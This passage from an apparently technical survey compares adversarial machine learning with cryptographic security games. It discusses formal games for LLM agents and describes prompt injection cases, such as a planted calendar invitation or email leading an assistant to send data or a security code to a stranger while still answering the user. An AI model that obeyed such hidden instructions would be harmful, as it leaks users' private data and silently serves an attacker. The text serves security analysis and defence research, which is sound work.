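The proof works only if each input has exactly one correct answer. In a generative task, such as translating a sentence, two different answers can both be valid, so a disagreement between *f* and the private circuit doesn't show that either is wrong. The defender also can't check whether an answer is valid, because it has seen only examples of valid ones.

Gluch and colleagues show that this is more than a gap in the proof by constructing a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence at certain resource levels. The task is based on a long computation that nobody can speed up much by running parts of it in parallel. A question of level ℓ contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own short proof, so it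 can also serve as a new question. For example, the answer to a level 100 question must reach at least level 110.

Half of the natural questions have level 1, a quarter have level 2, an eighth have level 3, and so on. Fewer than one in a trillion are above level 40, so a defender can do almost perfectly on natural questions by running the computation for a while during training and storing some certified states. Half of the questions are also encrypted, which hides their level.

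An attacker can defeat any such published model.

1. It takes a low-level question, encrypts it and asks the model for an answer.
2. It decrypts the answer, checks the proof and uses the answer as the next question.
3. It repeats this until the model fails. Because the steps get longer as the level rises, about two million answers are enough to get from level 1 to level 10¹².
4. Half the time, it sends the defender a fresh encryption of the question on which the model failed. Otherwise, it sends a natural unencrypted question.

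The model must eventually fail, because it can contain only states that the defender had time to compute. The defender can't recognise the hard question, because encryption hides its level and the mix of encrypted and unencrypted questions looks natural. The model is wrong on at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs.

In step 2 the attacker needs keys to decrypt the model's answers. If it could test the model only on unencrypted questions, the defender might publish a model that was deliberately weak on those and strong on encrypted ones. Each encrypted example in the task therefore comes with a spare decryption key, for a different identity from the one used to encrypt the question. The attacker collects these spare keys and encrypts its own questions for the matching identities.

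### Answering after seeing the question

An active defence can handle this attack with little computation. When it receives a question at level ℓ, it continues the computation from the state in the question for √ℓ more steps and updates the proof. If the question is encrypted, the defence does this under the encryption, without learning the level. An attacker of size about S can't produce a valid question much beyond level S, even with help from the published model, so about √S steps are enough. The defence needs so few steps because it starts from the high-level state that the attacker had to obtain to ask the question.

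This defence also rules out a transferable attack against defenders of size only slightly above √S. Its second phase uses nothing from training, so that phase alone is a defender of that size, and no attacker of size about S can fool it. The task therefore has neither such an attack nor an adversarial defence, but it does have an active defence.

The theorem limits the published model's computation per question to well below √S, while the defender may use about √S. Without that limit, the defender could escape the problem by publishing the procedure for continuing the computation.

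Classification tasks can't separate the two kinds of defence in this way. The defender could use the extra computation in its private flagging rule and flag any input where the result differed from the published model's answer. Since only one answer is correct, more frequent disagreement would be evidence of errors.

The dichotomy for classification requires opponents smaller than about √S, whereas the generative counterexample allows opponents somewhat larger than √S. The two theorems therefore don't show that generation and classification differ at the same resource gap. Generative tasks might still have a dichotomy at a quadratic gap, and classification tasks might not have one at a smaller gap.

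Gluch and colleagues present the generative result as formal evidence that more computation at the time of use can make a system more robust, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) reported for reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The result proves that there are tasks where extra computation helps in this way, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the active defence in the proof does not use its trained model and does a separate, certified calculation rather than reasoning for longer. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses*, found that none of the defences they tested improved on static ones, although all of them needed more computation for each answer.

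In a second constructed task, the limited resource is data instead of computing time. The level of a question is the number of signatures that its author can prove they know, and signatures are available only from examples. An active defence that trains on about K examples can draw roughly √K fresh ones after seeing the question, which lets it prove that it knows enough signatures to answer. No published model trained on K examples defends successfully, even against attackers that draw only slightly more than √K examples.

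### What the proofs assume

The dichotomy for classification needs no cryptographic assumption, only that the task is learnable. The constructed tasks depend on the following tools.

| Tool | What it does | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | hides a bit from anyone without the secret key | the classification task with a transferable attack |
| Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption | allows computation on encrypted data, with a separate decryption key for each identity | both generative tasks |
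| Non-parallelising languages | provide problems that need many steps in sequence | the task based on time |
| Incrementally verifiable computation | attaches a short proof to each state and updates it after every step | the task based on time |
| Strongly unforgeable signatures | provide values that a player can get only from examples | the task based on data |
| Zero-knowledge succinct arguments of knowledge | prove that someone knows many signatures without revealing them | the task based on data |

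Public-key encryption is by far the most established of these. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* used fully homomorphic encryption for its transferable attack, so the new construction improves on it in this respect.

The assumption about identity-based encryption is stronger than its name suggests, because the proofs also need the work for each step on encrypted data to stay the same however long the computation is. In some existing schemes this work grows with the computation's length, so the active defence would need more computation than the theorem allows. Bootstrapping avoids this growth under a further assumption, but Gluch and colleagues assume the property they need without working out the construction.

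Even if all these assumptions hold, the generative results apply to tasks that nobody would want a model to do. A valid answer in these tasks is either a certified state of an arbitrary computation or a proof of having collected signatures. No one has shown that writing or translating text has the same structure.

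## Security games for language models and agents

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a request such as "summarise my unread email" has many acceptable answers. Whether an answer does harm also depends on who asked for it and who will read it. This context matters even more for an *agent*, a program in which a language model also takes actions, such as sending messages or deleting files. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is legitimate if the user wanted a clean-up but an attack if an outsider planted it in something the agent reads.

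Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that, instead of comparing labels, early studies of harmful answers searched the text for fixed phrases and later ones asked another language model to judge the answers. A defence that filters its answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly even if both models miss the same harmful answers.

Researchers also almost always let the attacker send any text, with no limit on how far it may differ from an original input, because instructions for building a bomb are unwanted whatever the request was.

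### A predicate in place of a label

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues replace the label comparison with a *predicate*, a yes-or-no condition written φ. φ takes the prompt (the user's request), the context (whatever else the system reads, such as stored files and tool outputs) and the result, and is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Different companies or governments may choose different versions of φ.

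Their abstract system has two phases. In the learning phase, one or more rounds of training on a vast set of existing data, called the source, produce a model. In the inference phase, the system computes a result from a prompt, a context and the model. For an agent, the result is a program that the surrounding software runs.

Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant "What is my next meeting?" and the calendar shows a budget review at 14:00.

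| Result | φ |
|---|---|
| "The budget review at 14:00" | true |
| "The one that follows your current meeting" | false, because it is correct but useless |
| "The budget review at 16:00" | false, because it is wrong |
| a refusal | false, because it is useless |
| the right answer, plus a message sending the calendar to a stranger | false, because it is harmful |

The *completeness game* tests the system when nobody attacks it.

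1. The system trains its model on unaltered data.
2. An algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The system computes a result.
4. The game returns 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

A system is *p-complete* if the game returns 1 with probability at least *p* for every efficient B.

In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and context, and the game returns 1 if φ is false. Four flags determine what else the attacker may do.

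| Flag | Permission | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | inspect the model after a training round | the assistant runs on a model that anyone can download |
| inject_learn | change the data for a training round | the attacker publishes pages that end up in the training data |
| inject_infer | choose the context | the attacker sends an invitation that the assistant reads |
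| black_box | submit requests and read the results | the attacker has an account with the same service |

The simplest version sets two flags, which let the attacker see the finished model and choose the context. The attacker might choose the question about the next meeting and a context where one invitation contains an instruction to send the calendar to a stranger. It scores 0 if the assistant names the budget review at 14:00 and does nothing else. It scores 1 for any of the other four results in the table, including a refusal. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, by contrast, an attacker loses if its image is flagged.

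The full version adds the check for trivial wins, which Villa and colleagues need only when the attacker has changed the training data. Rando and colleagues mention a trivial attack that doesn't require access to the training data, in which the attacker asks a model to repeat harmful text they already have. The check doesn't exclude this attack, so φ would have to exclude it.

### What the baseline hides

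The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus the rate at which the system may fail without an attack, 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.95 and the attacker wins with probability 0.4, the advantage is 0.35.

However, the definition of completeness covers every efficient B, including one that writes malicious invitations. If the attacker in this example did not need to see the model, B could write the same invitation, so the system would be at most 0.60-complete. The baseline would rise to 40% and the advantage would fall to 0. As defined, the advantage measures only what an attacker gains by inspecting the model, querying it or changing its training data. A hidden instruction that works without any of these lowers *p* instead. Restricting B to requests and contexts from ordinary use would make the advantage count such instructions.

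A security claim is also uninformative without *p*. Every system is 0-complete, and no attacker can have a positive advantage over a baseline of 100%, so a system that refuses everything is perfectly secure under this definition.

The flags don't quite fit the calendar assistant either. In the game, the attacker always chooses the prompt, but someone who sends a calendar invitation can't choose what the user asks. A proof of security would still cover this weaker attacker, but an attack that succeeds in the game might depend on a request that no honest user would make. Turning off inject_infer also empties the context, so the game can't model an assistant that reads a calendar the attacker can't change.

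### Confidential training data

Villa and colleagues argue that strict confidentiality of training data conflicts with completeness. They use an existing privacy game in which the attacker chooses *n* − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The challenger adds one candidate at random and trains the model, and the attacker guesses which one was added. Here ε is the largest amount by which any attacker's chance of guessing correctly exceeds 1/2.

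Their argument concerns a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs.

1. Train the classifier on *n* correctly labelled photographs, and let *p* be the probability that it labels a new one correctly.
2. Swap the label on one training photograph and train again. The probability of a correct label can change by at most 2ε, since otherwise the attacker could use the classifier's answers to tell the two training sets apart.
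3. Continue until all *n* labels are swapped. The total change is at most 2*n*ε.
4. The final classifier has learned to call cats "dog" and dogs "cat". If the learner treats the two names alike, it has learned this just as well, so it labels a new photograph correctly with probability 1 − *p*.
5. The difference between *p* and 1 − *p* is therefore at most 2*n*ε, which gives *p* ≤ 1/2 + *n*ε.

With 10,000 photographs and an ε of one in a million, the classifier is right at most 51% of the time. If ε is negligible and *n* is polynomial in the security parameter, the classifier is hardly better than random guessing.

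The bound gives no information once *n*ε reaches 1/2. With 50,000 photographs, it reaches 1/2 when an attacker is allowed to guess right 50.001% of the time. The argument therefore rules out secrecy of cryptographic strength for every training example, but not the weaker guarantees that a company might offer. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about cats and dogs beyond these *n* examples. A model that had learned the two names elsewhere would not treat them alike.

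Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential data before training, treating it separately, or requiring in φ that the result reveal nothing confidential. They conclude that every confidentiality problem reduces to satisfying φ. That conclusion is too strong, because φ is checked on one result at a time. Suppose an assistant books a patient's appointment for 14:00 if a test was positive and for 15:00 if it was negative. Either booking is acceptable on its own, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the test result from the time. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs in which only the secret differs.

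### Splitting the predicate into modules

φ can combine two conditions, for example that a result is helpful and that it is harmless. Villa and colleagues propose one module for each. A "creative" module proposes a helpful result, and a "boring" one accepts it if it is harmless. If the boring module rejects the proposal, the user receives an empty result.

They claim that the combination is complete and secure against attackers with the same flags if both modules are. If the modules are *p*₁-complete and *p*₂-complete for their own conditions, the combination should be at least (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)-complete, so two 0.95-complete modules would give a combination that is at least 0.90-complete. Failure rates under attack also add up, so if each module fails at most 7% of the time, the combination should fail at most 14%.

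The proof sketch assumes that the combination fails only when one of the modules does, but it can also fail when the boring module correctly rejects proposals. Suppose the creative module always names the correct meeting but adds a colleague's medical details. The creative module is perfectly helpful, and the boring module is right to reject every proposal. Both modules are 1-complete, so by the proof sketch the combination should be too, but the user never gets an answer. An attacker who could provoke such additions would win every game without making either module fail.

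The completeness bound holds if the creative module's proposals usually meet both conditions. Counting an empty result as acceptable would also make the bound hold, but a system that never answered could then be complete. Without either change, the guarantee is narrower: a harmful result reaches the user only if the boring module wrongly accepts it. Filtering requests before they reach the model also has limits. Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that some language models have no efficient filter for harmful prompts.

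### What an assumed predicate is good for

Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, but there are still two advantages to assuming it. First, the defender has to meet the same standard with and without an attack. Second, an argument that doesn't depend on the content of φ, such as a corrected version of the argument about modules, applies to every choice of φ.

However, nobody can run the game. In the forgery game, a reduction can recognise when the attacker has won, but a reduction that uses φ has to work without knowing whether the attacker has won. An experimenter has to replace φ with human judges or a simpler rule. The argument about modules does not solve the problem by itself, because somebody still has to show that each module meets its own condition.

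The framework is most useful when φ is narrow enough to compute. For example, a program can check that an assistant sends messages only to addresses the user has named. Proofs and experiments can then use the same rule, but it misses every other kind of harm.

### Any failure or one chosen action

Untargeted and targeted attacks have close equivalents here. The security game is untargeted, since the attacker wins with any result that makes φ false. In a targeted version, the attacker would win only if the agent took one action fixed in advance, such as sending the calendar to a particular address.

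*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both in simulated environments for office work, messaging, travel and banking. Each user task comes with a program that checks whether the agent has done the task by examining its answer and the state of the environment, and each attacker task has a similar program. The office environment pairs each of 40 user tasks with each of 6 attacker tasks, for 240 pairs, and all four environments together have 629. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

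The targeted success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent does the attacker's task. The untargeted rate is the share in which the agent fails to do the user's task correctly or causes harmful side effects. In the next table, the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address.

| What the agent does | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
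|---|---|---|
| gives the right number and sends nothing | no | no |
| gives the wrong number and sends nothing | yes | no |
| gives no answer and sends nothing | yes | no |
| gives the right number and sends the code | yes | yes |

An agent can do what both the user and the attacker want, as in the last row, and the user may notice nothing. This has no parallel in image classification, where a model that gives the target label can't also give the correct one.

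Targeted and untargeted success rates also have different no-attack baselines. In 2024 the best agents solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks without an attack, so an attacker who did nothing would have had an untargeted success rate above 34%. The targeted baseline should be close to zero, because an agent is unlikely to send a security code to a stranger unprompted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) requires a defended agent to avoid the attacker's task, to finish the user's task under attack, and to do about as well as an undefended agent when there is no attack.

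### A game for hidden instructions

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which an attacker puts instructions into data that an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define a game for this one threat. The game compares two runs with the same user request. In one, the agent reads the attacker's text, and in the other it reads a benign text with the same permitted information but no hidden instructions. The agent is secure at level ε if, for every efficient attacker, the probability of a forbidden output differs by at most ε between the two runs.

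In the experiments, an output is forbidden if it contains a planted string. The string may be a code word a document tells the agent to print, a secret belonging to another customer, or the name of an action the user's policy rules out. If the string appears in 30 of 100 attacked runs and 1 of 100 benign runs, the measured advantage is 0.29.

This rule is easy to apply, but as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge, it misses paraphrased secrets, secrets that a reader could infer, and harmful actions without a planted name. It also misses a summary that the attacker has made false. Conversely, an agent that warns its user about a hidden instruction and quotes the name of the forbidden action would lose, even though it did nothing wrong. The rule scores actions that the agent proposes, whether or not any software carries them out.

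An exact rule makes simple proofs possible. Suppose a defence tries to delete the string before the model reads the text, and a second program blocks forbidden actions. If the deletion fails 10% of the time, the model produces the string on its own in 1% of the other cases, and the second program misses 5% of forbidden proposals, the agent carries out a forbidden action in at most about 0.5% of runs. This bound requires the 5% miss rate to hold for proposals that an attacker provokes, which may be harder to catch than typical ones.

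Siu and colleagues use a broader rule that takes the situation into account. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- the agent is still pursuing a task that the user may request and did request
- the action serves that task
- the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, or the action serves the task
- the information in the action goes only to places with permission to receive it.

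A recipe website may therefore tell a cooking agent to bake something at 350°F, but it may not tell the agent to email the user's data to a stranger. To apply these conditions, an observer would have to know which input caused each action and whether the action served the task. Siu and colleagues treat this knowledge as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

As written, the third condition never changes the verdict, because any action that meets the second also meets the third. This is a problem in Siu and colleagues' own example, where a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards the agent should use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But paying for the ingredients serves the task, so the action meets both conditions. The rule would work as intended if the second condition required the user to have authorised both the purpose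 and the details of the action.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a security game without specifying what an agent may disclose. It considers agents that fix a plan before reading any outside text. Each is compared with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, a program that allows or blocks actions, but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The attacker wins if a hidden instruction lets it distinguish two values of the user's private data that it could not distinguish by sending any text to the reference agent.

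In one of Dongol's examples, Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Someone emails the assistant telling it to send the calendar, without asking for a meeting, and it obeys. Dongol's rule doesn't count this as a leak, because the sender could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. Also sending Alice's private reset code would be a leak, because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

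The three rules for prompt injection give different verdicts on such cases.

| What the assistant does | Planted string | Siu and colleagues | Dongol |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends the calendar after a genuine meeting request | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| sends the calendar because an email ordered it to | violation only if the calendar contains a forbidden string | violation | allowed |
| reveals the reset code in different words | missed | violation | violation |
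| deletes an appointment because an email ordered it to | violation only if that action has a planted name | violation | outside the rule |

Dongol's rule suits a user who cares what outsiders learn, but not one who cares whom the assistant obeys. Because the rule compares pairs of runs, the appointment times that reveal a test result would also violate it if a hidden instruction had caused the pattern.

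His rule is also precise enough for a general theorem, which he checked with the proof software Isabelle/HOL. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call by the time the agent first reads outside text, every plan is secure against attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance.

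An assistant protected this way could not reply to an email after reading it. The rule doesn't measure this loss of function, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. For the same reason, a monitor that blocks every action passes the test, so Dongol recommends checking separately that the agent completes its tasks.

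## Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Researchers can remove some of the differences between attacking a classifier and attacking a cipher by defining the game more precisely. Other differences would remain under any rules, because they come from the models themselves, the need for human judgement, or what attackers can do outside the game.

### Who can tell that the attacker has won

In the encryption game, the challenger flips the coin, so it can score the adversary's guess. In the forgery game, it scores the adversary's attempt by running the signature check. With photographs, the right answer depends on what people see, which nothing in the game can compute.

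Other games about machine learning avoid this problem. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collects games in which an attacker tries to learn something about a model's training data. In *membership inference*, for example, the attacker wants to know whether that data included a particular record, such as a patient's file. The basic game runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set from a source of records.
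2. It flips a fair coin. On heads, it picks a record from the training set, and on tails, it draws a record from the source.
3. It trains a model on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the model and the record, and guesses how the coin fell.

The challenger created the secret, so it can score the guess exactly without interpreting the record, even if the record is a blurred photograph that people would label differently.

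The coin also fixes the baseline at 1/2, whereas experimenters have to measure a classifier's baseline. Salem and colleagues define advantage in general as (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), the same formula as the share of room left. When the baseline is hard to determine, they suggest redesigning the game, for instance by having the attacker choose between two equally likely values of a secret attribute.

A careless rule can still make the score in such a game misleading. In one published variant, the challenger shows the attacker a training record on heads and a record from outside the training set on tails. Suppose half of the source is copies of one record. That record is almost certain to be in the training set, so the attacker will see it only on heads. An attacker who ignores the model and guesses "heads" exactly when this record appears is right about 75% of the time. Drawing from the whole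 source on tails fixes the flaw. We can find this error with a short calculation, but no calculation can settle whether a heavily altered image of a cat still looks like a cat.

Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no obvious function determines whether a change preserves an image's content. Some of the best measures of image similarity used deep neural networks, the same kind of program whose robustness the measures were supposed to test.

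A game can do without such a function if it allows only changes that everyone agrees are harmless, such as those within a small pixel limit. Gilmer and colleagues also propose collecting families of content-preserving changes and keeping some families out of training. The altered images keep their stored labels, so a program can do the scoring, and the test shows how well a defence works against a kind of change that was not in its training. However, the test covers only changes that somebody thought of. A better definition can provide a computable substitute for human judgement, but it can't ensure that the two match on inputs nobody anticipated.

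### No parameter that drives attacks towards zero

Each bit added to a cipher's key halves the chance of guessing it. Trained models have no known setting with a comparable effect. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the July 2026 leaderboard correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images, so the attacker wins about 25% of games and can expect a win after about four images. Someone who guesses a 128-bit key wins with probability 2^(−128) and, at a billion guesses per second, can expect a win after about 10²² years.

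An early entry on that leaderboard lost 56% of its games in 2018. Reducing that to 25% took until 2024. This is an improvement by a factor of 2.3, slightly more than the factor of 2 gained by adding one bit to a cryptographic key. Image size can't serve as the security parameter either, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks succeed with smaller changes at higher resolutions.

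Cryptographers can also define security without such a parameter. In *concrete security*, they bound the success of every attacker with a stated running time and number of queries, rather than studying what happens as keys grow. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls the usual restriction to polynomial time a convenient convention that the theory could do without. A claim about a classifier could take the same form, for example that no attacker with the model's parameters, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and an hour on a stated machine wins more than 30% of games.

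Cryptographers derive a concrete bound from an estimate of how long the underlying hard problem takes to solve, and the bound covers every attacker within the budget. The leaderboard's 25%, however, is only what one set of attacks achieved, so a better attack with the same budget could exceed it.

Concrete bounds also show how much a reduction loses. Salem and colleagues call one privacy game reducible to another if any attack on the second gives an attack on the first with at least *c* times the advantage. If no attack on the first game can have an advantage above 0.01, then no attack on the second can have an advantage above 0.02 when *c* is 1/2. When *c* is 1/1000, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an advantage can't exceed 1.

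The estimates can be badly wrong. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes an encryption scheme whose designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^80 steps. Other researchers recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed setting and 30 minutes for another.

Concrete security therefore removes the formal objection that models have no security parameter. It doesn't make a failure rate of 25% small.

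### Unbroken is not the same as proved secure

The existing hardness proofs for classifiers apply to specially constructed tasks. Nobody has shown that fooling an ordinary image classifier would help factor large numbers or break a cipher. When a paper calls a practical defence secure without such a proof, "secure" often means that the attacks tried so far have failed.

That is weak evidence. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that three follow-up studies showed to be less robust than their designers had reported. The original tests had used attacks that missed existing adversarial examples. One warning sign is what they call *hardness inversion*, where a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. For example, a paper may report higher accuracy against attackers who have the model's parameters than against attackers who don't. A stronger attacker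 can always imitate a weaker one, so such a result means the test of the stronger attacker was incomplete.

Measuring robustness exactly within a pixel limit is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. NP-hardness only concerns the worst cases, so it can't serve as the hard problem that a reduction needs. A defender needs attacks to be hard on nearly all the images people submit, but on undefended networks a single gradient step is often enough to find an adversarial example. In practice, the hardness mostly hinders the tester, who can't rule out that an attack missed an adversarial example.

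Cryptography also rests on unproven assumptions, such as the assumption that factoring is hard. But Goldreich argues that simple assumptions are easier to judge, which is why cryptographers don't just assume that a complicated system is secure. Many schemes also rely on the same assumption about factoring, so every failed attempt to factor quickly supports all of them. A claim that one particular network resists attack is usually an assumption of its own, and evidence for it gives little reason to think that another network is secure.

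Goldreich also mentions the cryptographer Moni Naor's suggestion to classify assumptions by how hard it is to verify a counterexample. If someone claims to have factored a number, anyone can check this by multiplying the factors. A counterexample to a claim of robustness within a pixel limit is also fairly easy to verify, because a program can measure the change and compare the labels. A counterexample to the claim that no recognisable picture of a cat will fool the model is hard to verify, because people have to look at every proposed picture.

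Cryptographers worry about losing this advantage. Koblitz and Menezes cite a warning by Goldwasser and Kalai that the field could reach a point where the assumption behind a scheme is that the scheme itself is secure. Most practical defences for classifiers already rest on this kind of assumption. Rewriting the game can't change that. Changing it would take a proof, or a long record of failed attacks on a shared target, which public benchmarks have begun to provide.

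### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences partly fill this gap, since their guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard. A common method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most frequent label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning label, and *p*₂ an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance of

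r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *r* is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

No attacker who stays within that distance can change the label. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because *p*₁ and *p*₂ are estimates from a sample. Testing more copies can make this chance as small as the defender likes. The number of copies resembles a security parameter, but it controls how reliable the certificates are, not how many images an attacker can alter successfully.

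In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, but doesn't establish that the current label is right. An adversarial example can therefore receive a certificate. Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores the image and outputs the same label 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the formula still gives every image a certified distance of 0.34.

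A certificate for one measure of distance can also guarantee little under another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a certificate for a straight-line distance of 0.5 covers changing all of them at once by at most 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, which is far below the usual limit of 8/255. Such certificates are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture. An attacker who can see the certificates learns which changes to rule out when searching for an attack.

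How much these objections matter depends on what the certificates are for. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 unaltered test photographs correctly and has a certificate of at least *r* for each of the 60. An attacker who may change each photograph by less than *r* can win on at most 40 of the 100. This limit holds for every such attacker, and a set of trial attacks can't establish it. Someone who receives a stranger's photograph with a certificate learns much less, because the photograph may already be an adversarial example.

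Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. This concern is about how people interpret certificates and doesn't affect the bound in the example. The more serious problem is that such bounds are weak. One certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had an accuracy of 33% at 8/255, so attackers may win on the other 67% of images. Requiring correct labels and the right measure of distance would improve the definition, but it wouldn't make the certified distances larger.

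### Attackers who don't play

Gilmer and colleagues propose checking, for any game of this kind, whether the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error. If so, the game may omit something important about the system's security.

The main example is the stop sign. A subtle alteration to the sign may not fool the model in a particular self-driving car, but an attacker can knock the sign over. The car's designers already have to prepare for missing signs, because the wind blows signs over and some junctions that need a sign don't have one. Pedestrians also wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A perfectly robust sign classifier would therefore prevent only one of several ways to cause the same crash.

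Other attackers have to deceive people as well as machines. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, but a clerk who looks at the image would reverse the payment. Traditional forgery may deceive both the software and the clerk. An intruder who has to pass a camera and a guard would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

Defenders have options outside the game too. A phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture, a voice assistant can notify its owner of every command, and a website can ban a user after the first prohibited upload. These measures can prevent harm without making the classifier more robust.

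People usually justify a narrow game by saying that it tests one component. The encryption game also leaves out burglary and bribery, and it is still useful to know that the cipher isn't the weak point. This argument is good when the other routes are difficult or well guarded, but knocking over a road sign is easy, and there is little to prevent it.

Researchers can widen the game by scoring crashes instead of wrong labels and letting the attacker change anything at the junction. This would include the fallen sign, but the game would be much harder to run, and an attacker might still find something it left out. Gilmer and colleagues prefer games based on observed attacks. They praise a spam filter designed to resist the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time, although it would still have made errors against the worst possible attacker. Similarly, companies often use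 statistical malware detectors, for instance to decide which programs human analysts should examine first, knowing that a motivated attacker can fool them.

### Averages and attackers who choose their inputs

The expected success rate is an average over test images, but a real attacker may be able to choose the image and try again. At a success rate of 25%, ten independent tries give a 94% chance of at least one win.

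An attacker can succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is more vulnerable to it than the most accurate ordinary model. The robust model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered photographs, so 20 random ones produce at least one error 73% of the time. The ordinary model mislabels 0.5%, which reduces that chance to 10%.

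A very low average error doesn't make a model secure either. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model mislabelled fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. Random testing would rarely reveal such errors, but an attacker searches for them deliberately.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, argues in a separate passage that the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The images that the fast gradient sign method produces take up no volume in the space of possible images, yet undefended models misclassify most of them. He also thinks it is unrealistic to assume that attackers are always present or never present, so the test set attack alone shouldn't decide which model is better.

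Privacy researchers have had similar trouble with averages. Salem and colleagues distinguish games by who chooses the record that the attacker asks about.

| Who chooses the record | What the game measures |
|---|---|
| the challenger, at random | the risk to an average person |
| nobody during play, because it is fixed in advance | the risk to one particular person |
| the attacker | the worst-case risk, including the risk to unusual people |

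A membership attack with an overall accuracy of only 50% can still identify a few people reliably. Some researchers therefore report the share of training records an attack identifies when it is allowed to wrongly flag very few records from outside the training set. Similarly, an image game could let the attacker choose the starting photograph, and researchers could report results for the most vulnerable images separately.

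In a worst-case game, if the model and the permitted inputs are fixed before play and the model has any adversarial example, some short program prints that example. The claim that no efficient attacker can win is then false, even if nobody knows how to write the program. Hash functions, which turn long messages into short values, raise the same difficulty. Two messages must share a value, so some program prints such a pair. Game designers can avoid the problem by training a fresh model in each game or drawing the starting image at random. However, a theorem about freshly trained models gives no certainty about the one model a company has deployed.

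Better definitions can remove this limit more fully than the others discussed here, by stating who picks the input and how many attempts count. Cryptographers have had to do the same. Koblitz and Menezes note that the classic definitions consider an attack on a single user, whereas an attacker who targets *n* users at once may have *n* times the chance of breaking into at least one account. For a cipher with a failure probability of 2^(−128), targeting 8 billion users raises the total to only about 2 in 10²⁹. A classifier that fails 25% of the time has no such margin, so a more realistic definition makes it look worse.

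### The same complaints about ciphers

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they added that even elegant definitions fail to cover many types of attack.

The best-known omissions from the standard encryption game are *side channels*. A device may take longer, or draw more power, when it processes a 1 in the secret key than when it processes a 0, so an attacker who measures time or power can learn the key without breaking the cipher. Some researchers have extended the game by letting the attacker learn a limited amount, such as half the bits of the key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit in practice, since it depends on how the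 device is built and how close the attacker can get. Remedies can also create new weaknesses. Dummy steps make the timing uniform, but an attacker who causes faults can recognise a dummy step because disturbing it doesn't change the output.

The encryption of web traffic went through several rounds of proof and attack.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | A proof covers the method used in TLS 1.0, but leaves out the padding that fills up short messages. |
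| 2003 | An attack uses the server's reactions to bad padding to recover parts of messages. |
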